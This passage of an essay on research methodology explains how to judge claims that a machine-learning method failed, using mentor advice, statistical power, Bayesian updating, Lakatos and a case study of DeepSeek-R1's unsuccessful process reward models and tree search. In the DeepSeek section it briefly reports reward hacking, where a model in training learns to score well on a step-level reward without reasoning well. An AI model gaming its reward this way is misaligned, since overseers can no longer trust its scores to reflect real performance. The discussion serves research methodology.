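Suppose a newcomer asks a mentor about doubt training, the invented method from the beginning, and the mentor is discouraging. She might mean any of these:

| Statement | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not supervise this." | The mentor's interests and expertise | She takes on such a project. |
| "This is a poor use of your first project." | The newcomer's time and the alternatives | Newcomers who choose it learn as much as the others. |
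| "This method does not work." | The method | It succeeds under the conditions she has in mind. |

None of these statements implies either of the others. The mentor may decline to supervise doubt training because she has never fine-tuned a model. It may be a poor first project because forty experienced teams are already working on it, and they probably wouldn't be if it were hopeless. Even if it doesn't work, finding out why might make an excellent first project. In February 2025, Nanda listed the SAE projects that most interested him, starting with those that would measure SAEs' fundamental problems.

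Nanda's career guide also shows how easily somebody could misreport such advice. His warning about fads is about the longer projects that come after a beginner's first projects, which last one to five days. He deliberately puts it after the section on those first projects, because at that point people should just learn and not worry about novelty. He even counts using SAEs among the four techniques that every beginner must be able to code, so he did not write that SAEs are a poor choice for a first project. He also asks readers to treat the warning as a nudge and to ignore it if they have a direction they believe in.

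When a mentor says "don't bother with SAEs", she could mean any of the three, and the newcomer has to work out which. If she was talking about one person's schedule and the newcomer repeats it as "she says SAEs don't work", the newcomer has turned it into a claim about the method.

### Why mentors screen, and what it costs

Mentors have good reasons to turn down topics without proving them hopeless. Nanda planned to take about 32 applicants into a first phase and about eight into a 12-week research phase, in which they work in pairs and meet with him for an hour and a half each week. At the 40 hours a week that MATS expects, each pair works 960 hours on its project and gets 18 hours with him. If he can see in two minutes that a project will probably fail, the pair should be glad to hear it. He argues that good judgement about research takes a long time to acquire, because feedback is slow,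 but very little time to use, so a mentor can easily share it.

Nanda has noticed that beginners often become confident in a direction well before they learn to recognise a bad idea. He adds that many mentors are not great researchers either, and that at least one recent paper with his name on it is surely "substantially false".

When many newcomers hear the same discouraging verdict on a method, it becomes more likely that none of them will try it. Suppose there are 120 newcomers, as many as MATS had fellows in the summer of 2026, and each independently has a 2% chance of choosing method X. The chance that nobody tries X is then 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. If a discouraging word from a mentor cuts each newcomer's chance to 0.2%, the chance that nobody tries X rises to 0.998¹²⁰, or about 79%.

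| Who hears the verdict | Expected number who try X | Chance that nobody tries X |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.4 | 9% |
| Half of them | 1.3 | 26% |
| Everybody | 0.24 | 79% |

The verdict hardly changes anything for a single newcomer, who would almost certainly have chosen something else anyway. But it makes it likely that the whole group will leave X untested, and then nobody will find out if the verdict was wrong. (Whether a newcomer should follow such a verdict is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

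Researchers are unlikely to abandon SAEs this way. Shallow Review estimates that sparse coding, the research area that includes SAEs, has the equivalent of 50 to 100 people working on it full-time. But researchers could abandon a method like doubt training, which has one failed trial and no supporters, after a few conversations.

Having many mentors helps, as the middle row of the table shows, and those at MATS do disagree. Conmy is interested in SAEs, Sharkey prefers his own alternative, and MATS's page *Neel Nanda* describes him as more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability but more optimistic about practical uses. Courses and guides reach far more people, however, and much of what newcomers read about SAEs leads back to Nanda, so a verdict they find in five places may be one person's opinion. He wrote the career guide, gave the interview on BlueDot's core list, wrote the post that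 MAIA paraphrases, and co-wrote the DeepMind post and Kantamneni's study. By August 2025 he had also mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies.

Conflicting advice can also slow newcomers down. One reader commented on the career guide that they would follow links until an article said to do something else, then wonder whether to switch, and that they got much less done as a result. Nanda answered a similar question by recommending that people try things. He thinks a weekend on a small project teaches people more about whether a field suits them than a lot of reading does.

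## When a short dismissal is justified

Newcomers can't try everything, and someone who tells them a new method doesn't work will usually be right, because most new methods fail. Newcomers still have to decide how much to believe the claim and what to do about it.

### The case for short verdicts

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to the transformer, the design behind most language models (their count of 20 includes the unmodified design). Nearly all the changes came with claims of improvement over the standard design. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, six changes seemed to help, seven made no clear difference and six seemed to do harm. Only two improvements were still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and training with one of those two broke down at 3 billion parameters.

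Small adjustments succeed even less often. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent run 700 experiments on training a small language model. In two days, the agent found 20 changes that sped up training, or about 3% of the experiments. The other 680 don't each need a careful statement of the conditions under which they were run.

Anyone who waits for complete evidence will never dismiss a method. After doubt training fails once, for example, a defender can still point out that 728 of the 729 combinations of conditions counted earlier are untested.

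A short verdict may also rest on more evidence than anyone has published. A researcher who has watched four groups try a method and give up may have no paper to cite. Nanda's team likewise changed direction because of several results combined, including other teams' failures.

These are good reasons to expect a new method to fail, but the base rate is conditional too. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each change, and they limit their conclusion to the changes they selected. One combination that made no clear difference at 1.2 billion parameters ranked at the top at 3 billion. A base rate also describes the odds before anyone tests a particular method. If a mentor's only reason for saying that doubt training doesn't work is that most such ideas fail, she has added no evidence about it, and a listener who already knew the base rate shouldn't lower his estimate of its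 chances again.

### How much one failure should count

The effect of a failure depends on how likely the experiment was to succeed if the method works. This probability is the experiment's detection power, d. The experiment may also report a success when the method doesn't work, with probability f. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

How much a failed test lowers the probability that a method works depends on d. Suppose the odds that the method works are even before the test, and f is 5%. If d is 60%, a failed test changes the odds to 0.40/0.95 = 0.42, a probability of about 30%. If d is 95%, the odds become 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, a probability of about 5%.

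| Detection power | Chance that the method works, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 47% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% |

"Works" needs a definite meaning here, such as reducing false answers by a certain amount in the setting tested. Suppose a model gives false answers to 30% of the 500 medical questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and the doubt-training team uses a statistical test with a 5% false-success rate. The team would detect a drop of 9 percentage points about 95% of the time, a 5.5-point drop about 60% of the time, and a 3-point drop only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a 3-point drop 95% of the time would take about 5,000 questions.

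Even that assumes the team has found a setting at which the method works. If one setting in ten works, three settings chosen at random will include a working one only 27% of the time. Detection power then can't be much above 27%, however many questions the team uses, and a failure lowers a 50% chance that the method works only to about 43%. A bug in the code would reduce the power further.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language research, and newer studies describe the same problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a question when checking which brands language models recommend. With five repeats, a standard test detects even a large difference only 15–19% of the time, a range that includes the 17% in the table.

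*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on whether models can improve by training on their own answers. The researchers counted the problems a model became able to solve and those it could no longer solve, a measure with about a tenth of the statistical power of ordinary accuracy. A pilot with 112 problems would have led them to conclude, wrongly, that two training methods did not differ.

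Xu and colleagues' main experiment included a positive control, in which the model learned from a stronger model. The control improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved performance on at most two. Because the control succeeded, self-training's failure on these problems is informative. On the ten problems the original model had never solved, even the control showed no significant advantage, and Xu and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

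A positive control isn't always enough to justify a short dismissal, because it can pass when its own effect is large and the effect of interest is too small to detect. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, the controls passed, but the researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

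It is therefore better to state which effects the experiment has ruled out. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), a finance paper, uses the term "vacuous null" for a result that is compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models. In one test, the researchers concluded only that any effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, a limit they had set in advance. When they grouped related data points, they could no longer rule out a larger effect, so they claimed only that they had not detected an effect.

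### From one setting to the next

A good test may show that doubt training fails on medical questions, but a newcomer may want to use it on legal ones. Suppose the method works in some unknown share of settings, and that before any test every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that it works in the next setting is:

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

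Here p is the share, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance is 1/2 before any test, 1/3 after one failure and 1/7 (about 14%) after five, which is still much too high to conclude that the method "doesn't work".

The formula starts from 1/2, which is generous if most methods fail. Starting from 1/10 instead gives 1/(n + 10), or about 9% after one failure and 7% after five. The formula also assumes that every test would have detected a success. With weaker tests, each failure should lower the estimate by less.

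The most doubtful assumption is that the settings already tried and the next one are independent draws from the same pool. If five settings are so alike that the method must work in all of them or none, five failures count as one, and the chance stays at 1/3. Real cases usually fall between 1/7 and 1/3. Most of the studies of sparse autoencoders used Gemma 2 models, and the unlearning attacks used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so counting teams overstates how independent these failures are. If the next model is a thousand times larger, it may not belong to the same pool, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

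### Five retellings of one failure

If five people report the result of the same experiment, there has still been only one failure, and the chance stays at 1/3. A listener who mistakes the five reports for five separate failures will put it at 1/7.

People can give one expert cited repeatedly almost as much weight as several different experts. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. The other two groups read four articles that said it would and one that said it wouldn't. In one of these groups, the four positive articles each cited a different expert, and in the other they all cited the same expert. On a 100-point scale, agreement that the economy would improve was 15 points higher with four experts than in the first group, and 13 points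 higher with one expert cited four times.

The 2-point difference was not significant, but with 80 people per group the experiment could have missed a true difference of several points. Further experiments gave similar results, including one with student essays, whose writers could not have checked the experts' claims. The readers were good at recognising which sources the texts had cited, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition.

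People seem to become warier when one source is repeated many times. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw up to ten invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few supporting posts raised confidence whether they cited one expert or several. Later posts raised it further only if they cited new experts. But every post named its expert, whereas someone who says that doubt training doesn't work may not name an experiment. The earlier retelling studies suggest that few listeners will ask for one.

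A retelling can still add evidence if the speaker has tried the method or checked the original work. If the speaker's own attempt failed, the listener should count it as a second failure, but should not count agreement with the original result as another.

### What to believe and what to work on

Suppose a newcomer thinks doubt training has a 20% chance of working. "It probably won't work" is then correct, but it doesn't settle whether to try it. If a four-week project has a 60% chance of detecting an effect when the method works, it has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of finding that the method works. If that finding would save other researchers 100 weeks, the expected saving is 12 weeks, three times the length of the project. If it would save them only 20 weeks, the expected saving is 2.4 weeks, and the time saved wouldn't by itself justify the project.

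The answer also depends on who else is trying. If other teams run equally good, independent tests, the newcomer's project matters most when all of them miss a method that works:

| Other teams | Chance that only the newcomer finds a success | Expected saving if success saves 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12 weeks |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8 weeks |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.9 weeks |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1 weeks |

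The four-week project is barely worthwhile with one other team and not worthwhile with two, although the method's chance of working is 20% in every row. The calculation leaves out what the newcomer would learn and the value of confirming someone else's result, both of which could justify the project anyway. It also leaves out false successes, which would reduce the project's value.

An unlikely method that nobody has tried can be a better project than a promising one that many teams are testing. If an AI agent can test a method overnight, as Karpathy's did with small changes to training, lack of time is a poor reason to dismiss it. Agents don't help much with methods like debate, which need human judges. A 20% chance of success may justify a research project, but it would be far too low for a company that wanted to rely on doubt training as a safeguard.

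### When defenders keep finding exceptions

Supporters of a failed method can also make the mistake of explaining away every negative result, blaming first the model's size, then the questions, then the learning rate. Each explanation may be reasonable, but together they can keep people working on a useless method for years. Meehl (1990) described the same choice in psychology, between amending a theory and deciding to "give it up as a bad job and start working on something else".

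The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a reasonable defence from an endless one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a core of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers may keep the core and change the assumptions around it. A programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new, unexpected predictions and some of them come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes predict nothing new or the new predictions keep failing.

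Newton's theory was progressive because it let Halley predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. It happened in Russia instead, and Marxists came up with an explanation only afterwards.

Lakatos drew the distinction for theories, but it is useful for methods too. In the debate studies, blaming GPT-4's weak arguments was a progressive defence, because it implied that stronger debaters would do better, and they did. Blaming the judges' inability to ask questions implied that letting them ask would help, but it didn't.

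Lakatos also thought a programme was degenerating if it ended up solving only problems it had created. Nanda makes a similar complaint about incremental research on sparse autoencoders.

But a degenerating programme can recover. In 1974, Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987, James Flynn reported that people scored much higher than their parents or grandparents had, a gain that heredity could not explain.

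Lakatos therefore separated judging a programme from advising researchers whether to continue it. They could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hardly different from no standard, while one that does would end programmes that might have recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open problem. Someone choosing a project can partly resolve it by separating how likely a method is to work from whether to try it. A run of failed predictions should lower the estimated probability that the method works, but whether it is still worth trying also depends on the time and money required, the potential benefit and the number of other teams working on it.

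### What a defender should predict in advance

According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on another of Meehl's papers, he thought a failed theory worth saving if it had already made precise and unexpected predictions. A new method like doubt training has no such record, so its defenders should have to make a prediction before they get another exception. They should state:

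- which condition they blame for the failure, and a setting where the method should succeed without it;
- the metric, the baseline, the smallest improvement that would count, and an equal tuning budget for both methods;
- how likely the test is to detect that improvement if they are right;
- one further result that nobody would expect if the method were useless;
- which claim they will give up if the test fails.

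For doubt training, the commitment might read:

> We blame the size of the model. At ten billion parameters, with 20 trials for each method, the rate of false answers on 5,000 new medical questions will be at least 3 percentage points lower with doubt training than with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain will come from questions that the original model answers differently when asked repeatedly. If we are right, this test has a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. If it doesn't, we will stop blaming the model's size.

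If the odds were even before this test and its false-success rate was 5%, a failure would leave about a 10% chance that doubt training works at that size. The defenders could not object that the test was too weak, because they had agreed on its power beforehand. They could still propose another condition, but they would need a new prediction and someone willing to pay for a new test.

Critics should also say in advance which result would change their minds. Otherwise, someone who says that doubt training doesn't work could dismiss every success as a special case or attribute it to a weak baseline.

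## How to recover the scope of a negative finding

Defenders and critics need to know what the original experiment tested before they can make such predictions. The steps below show how to find this out for any claim that a method failed.

| Step | What to look for | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the first source. | A paper or post by the people who ran the experiment, including any later version | The claim is hearsay. Treat it as the speaker's opinion. |
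| 2. Copy the exact claim. | The sentence in the results, with its tense and any caveat near it | If only the title or abstract makes the claim, the experiment may not support it. |
| 3. List the conditions. | Model, data, task, metric, baseline, tuning budget and implementation | Write "not stated". Don't guess, and don't assume that the condition made no difference. |
| 4. Look for a positive control. | A case where the same code and test did detect a success | A bug or a weak test could explain the failure. |
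| 5. Read the interval. | The range of effects that fit the data | The method may still have a useful effect. |
| 6. Search for later work. | Papers that changed one condition and kept the rest | Nobody may have tested the claim beyond its original conditions. |
| 7. Rewrite the sentence. | The conditions that would change the listener's decision | If too few are known, say who reported the failure and that the details are unpublished. |

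### Reading the interval

A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large enough to matter. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects at or above a threshold the researchers chose in advance, usually the smallest effect that would matter.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit of the chosen size or more and the other to rule out a harm that large. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits, so a reader can often do the test with a published interval. If the claim is only that a method doesn't help enough, only the upper limit matters.

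Suppose doubt training is worthwhile only if it reduces the share of false answers by at least 3 percentage points. About 30% of the answers are false with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Questions | Measured fall | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 points | −4.3 to 5.3 | Doubt training could be harmful, useless or well worth having. |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | −1.0 to 2.0 | Any benefit is too small to matter. |
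| 50,000 | 1.0 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | There is a benefit, but it is too small to matter. |

A paper might describe either of the first two results as "no significant difference", but only the result from 5,000 questions is good evidence against the method. With 50,000 questions, the difference is significant, and someone who read only that would think doubt training had succeeded.

If a paper gives the scores and the number of questions but no interval, the reader can estimate one:

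difference ± 1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of false answers and n is the number of questions. If both models answered the same questions, this estimate is usually too large, because only the questions that exactly one model got right affect the comparison. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes McNemar's test, the standard test for this case. If the two models differ on 60 of the 500 questions, the standard error is √60/500, or about 1.5 points instead of 2.9.

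In the same paper, Card and colleagues examined claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks. They estimated that on one task, with 1,725 test examples, a statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 1.6 points. The average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons across the tasks had adequate power.

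GLUE is long out of date, but the warning applies to any small test set. Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect, because only unusually large differences will be statistically significant. A second team that plans its experiment around the exaggerated figure may use too few questions and miss the real effect.

### Constraints on generality

Authors could save readers much of this work. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, complained that few psychology papers identify the population their findings apply to, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one possible. They proposed that every paper reporting original research should include a statement that identifies and justifies the target population. The doubt-training team might write:

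> We expect the same result with other medical questions and other models of about one billion parameters, because nothing in the method depends on those differences. We do not know whether it holds for larger models, other subjects or other learning rates. We have no reason to think that the type of graphics chip matters.

According to FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, readers should assume that any condition a COG statement doesn't list has no effect on whether the result will recur. Authors therefore have a reason to think hard about what they leave out, because another team can show that an omitted condition matters.

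A statement of this kind also prevents some arguments about replication. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) points out that people often can't agree afterwards on whether a second study repeated the first, because they can interpret any difference in procedure as important or trivial. If a second team got doubt training to work on legal questions, that would not contradict the statement above, but success on nursing-exam questions with a similar model and the same learning rates would.

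### A claim about DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Some people concluded from its report that process reward models and tree search don't work for reasoning.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines its output for step t as the probability that the step is correct, given the question q and the steps so far:

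pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ)

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, so it gets the full outcome reward, but a good PRM would reject the step.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) tries many partial solutions. The model writes several possible next steps, a second model, called a value model, estimates how promising each one is, and the search explores the highest-rated branches more. AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at Go, combined this kind of search with repeated training.

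Retellings of DeepSeek's result kept different amounts of detail. Soon after the release, thezvi praised the company in *On DeepSeek's r1* for explaining why both methods "ultimately didn't work", and linked to an argument that the problems with PRMs could be solved. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Is PRM Necessary?* that the report demonstrated that PRMs "did not yield significant gains". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) keeps an important condition by saying that PRMs are unnecessary where a program can check the final answer.

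### What DeepSeek wrote

The first source is DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its "Unsuccessful Attempts" passage, which moved from the main text to an appendix in a later version, begins with a caveat that the failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a model in training learns to get high scores from the PRM without reasoning well, which researchers call reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes extra computation. DeepSeek concludes that the advantages of PRMs were limited compared with the computation they added during large-scale reinforcement learning. But it says PRMs are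 good at picking the best of several answers and can help guide a search.

DeepSeek had a model tag its reasoning steps, used tree search guided by a value model to find answers, and trained both models on the results. It planned to repeat this many times. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had trouble training a value model good enough for the first model to keep improving. It still concludes that tree search can improve a model's answers without further training.

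Both failures therefore concern training, and DeepSeek recommends both methods for other uses. However, the passage's claim that introducing a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" is too broad. DeepSeek cites earlier work for it but gives no measurements of its own.

| Condition | Process reward models | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning | Repeated rounds of search and training |
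| Model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data | Not stated | "Collected prompts", with no further details |
| Metric | Not stated | Not stated |
| Baseline | Apparently the same training without a PRM | Not stated |
| Tuning budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Implementation | A PRM that is itself a trained model | Tagged steps, limited branches and a value model trained beforehand |
| Positive control | None described; PRMs could pick good answers, but there are no scores | None described; search could improve answers without training, but there are no scores |

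The missing model size could matter a great deal. DeepSeek writes in the same appendix that it first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Rewarding correct final answers, the method behind R1's success, did not meaningfully improve those models' scores on AIME, a maths competition. The method began to work with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

DeepSeek says it also tried PRMs and tree search in "the early stages." It doesn't say which models it used, but if they were the small ones, the method that later succeeded would have failed the same test, and the failures would be weak evidence against PRMs or tree search.

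Even the small models failed only under some conditions. Elsewhere in the report, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary instruction training.

DeepSeek also gives no scores for its failed attempts, so there is no interval to read. It does give the learning rate, the number of training steps and the scores for its successful run, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The passage in *Is PRM Necessary?* that uses the phrase "did not yield significant gains" reports no statistical test, though the wording suggests one. It gives an experienced team's judgment, which has some value, but a reader can't tell from it how large any missed benefit might be.

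### What happened when other teams changed the conditions

Before R1, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that outcome feedback was enough to keep final-answer errors low and needed fewer labels. Process feedback, or something close to it, helped when the reasoning itself had to be right. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where the result can be checked reliably and completely. DeepSeek's decision to reward correct answers in maths and programming fits this advice, so the two findings don't conflict.

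People arguing for PRMs most often cite Lightman and colleagues (2023), who released 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition maths problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, credits them with showing that step-level supervision can improve reasoning. DeepSeek cites their work as a way to choose among several answers, which it says PRMs do well.

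Even in that use, a PRM that helps a weaker model may not help a stronger one. Feng and colleagues had a PRM with 72 billion parameters choose among 8 to 64 answers that R1 and another strong model, QwQ-32B, gave to competition problems. The PRM brought little or no benefit, and often did worse than taking the most common answer. R1 was also better than the PRM at finding mistakes in solutions, scoring 83.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, compared with the PRM's 78.3.

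DeepSeek's complaint about automatic labels was fair at the time. One early method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by how often the final answer is correct. In Feng's results, a process reward model trained on such labels scored 28.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one built on the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained on Lightman's human labels.

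Newer methods need less human labelling. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checks each step of a solution, predicts whether the final answer is right, and receives a reward only for that prediction. Because careful checking leads to better predictions, the model learns to judge steps without step labels. With 3,200 training solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. These results weaken the objection about labels, but a PRM that finds mistakes well may still be vulnerable to reward hacking.

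*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses reward hacking. It confirms that a process reward model can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions, and corrects for this by comparing each solution with others that have the same outcome. If two wrong solutions score 0.9 and 0.7, subtracting their average leaves +0.1 and −0.1, so neither earns much just for looking convincing.

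With this correction and another that gives less weight to unstable scores, the PRM brought consistent gains in maths without being retrained. The gains came from the corrections and not simply from adding step scores, which suggests that DeepSeek's negative result was real but depended on the implementation. The method still needs final answers that a program can check.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports gains in reinforcement learning, but measured against other PRMs. A better PRM could still perform worse than outcome rewards alone, so this comparison doesn't resolve DeepSeek's objection.

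The evidence on tree search is mixed. rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues published in the same month as R1, repeated rounds of search and training much as DeepSeek had tried to. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists it among the works that established this approach. However, rStar-Math started with a 236-billion-parameter model and ended with a 7-billion-parameter one, so some of the small model's ability may have come from the large model rather than the search. *DeepSearch* (2025) changes the search method. It compares steps across the whole tree to choose which one to extend next, instead of working down from the top each time.

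*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a negative result from using a PRM to guide a search without further training. This is close to a use that DeepSeek had recommended. The conditions are in the abstract, which describes the work as a case study of 23 maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model and its PRM. A reader can complete much of step 3 from that description.

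| Work | What differed from DeepSeek's attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Measured errors in the reasoning as well as in the answers | Process feedback helped with the reasoning. |
| Lightman and colleagues | Human labels for each step | Step-level supervision improved reasoning in maths. |
| rStar-Math | Maths only, with a large model to start the process | Repeated search and training worked. |
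| Feng and colleagues | The PRM chose among finished answers from strong models | Taking the most common answer often did better. |
| Cinquin and colleagues | The PRM guided a search, with no training | Negative |
| *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | Corrected the step scores | Process rewards helped in maths. |

None of these teams changed exactly one of DeepSeek's conditions, and they couldn't have, because DeepSeek didn't publish most of them. Their successes refute the claim that the methods don't work for reasoning, but they can't show why DeepSeek's own attempts failed. A fair version of the claim would be:

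In early experiments, DeepSeek found that process reward models added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation, and that it was hard to keep improving a model through tree search. It did not publish the models, scores or tuning from those experiments, and it did not rule the methods out. Other teams have reported success with both methods in maths.

### Which conditions to keep

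That version is too long for most conversations. A speaker can shorten it by keeping only the conditions that would change the listener's choice if they had been different. Whether a program can check the answers is often such a condition, while the type of graphics chip rarely is.

| What the listener wants to do | A sentence that would help |
|---|---|
| Train a model on maths problems with known answers, on a small budget | "DeepSeek found that a process reward model wasn't worth the extra computation, so start by rewarding correct answers." |
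| Train a model to write proofs | "DeepSeek could check final answers, which you can't do with a proof, so its result may not apply to you." |
| Pick the best of several answers from a strong model | "DeepSeek thought process reward models were good at this, but try taking the most common answer first." |
| Repeat DeepSeek's experiment with a larger model | "DeepSeek didn't say how large its models were, so we don't know whether yours is larger." |

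An unknown condition can matter as much as a well-known one. A speaker who doesn't know the listener's plans should at least mention the task and the baseline, so that the listener knows what the method failed to do and what did better.

### Three questions to ask in conversation

Someone who hears that "X doesn't work" can recover much of its scope by asking:

- Who tried it, and on what?
- What did it lose to?
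- Has anyone got it to work since?

The speaker may well know the answers. In the experiments on spoken forecasts, people remembered how reliable a forecast was even when they had left that out of their message. If the speaker can't say who tried X, the listener has learned only that X has a bad reputation.

Asking what the method lost to shows whether it had no effect or was just worse or needed more resources than another method. If the answer is "nothing, it just failed", the listener should ask how the team knew its code worked. Asking about later successes often reveals the most important condition, because a speaker who knows of a later success will usually explain why it was different.

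Someone who repeats the claim about DeepSeek might answer that the company tried both methods while developing R1, that rewarding correct answers was cheaper and worked better, and that a few teams have since had success in maths. A newcomer who wants to train a model to write proofs would then know that rewarding correct answers may not be an option, and that PRMs are still worth considering.
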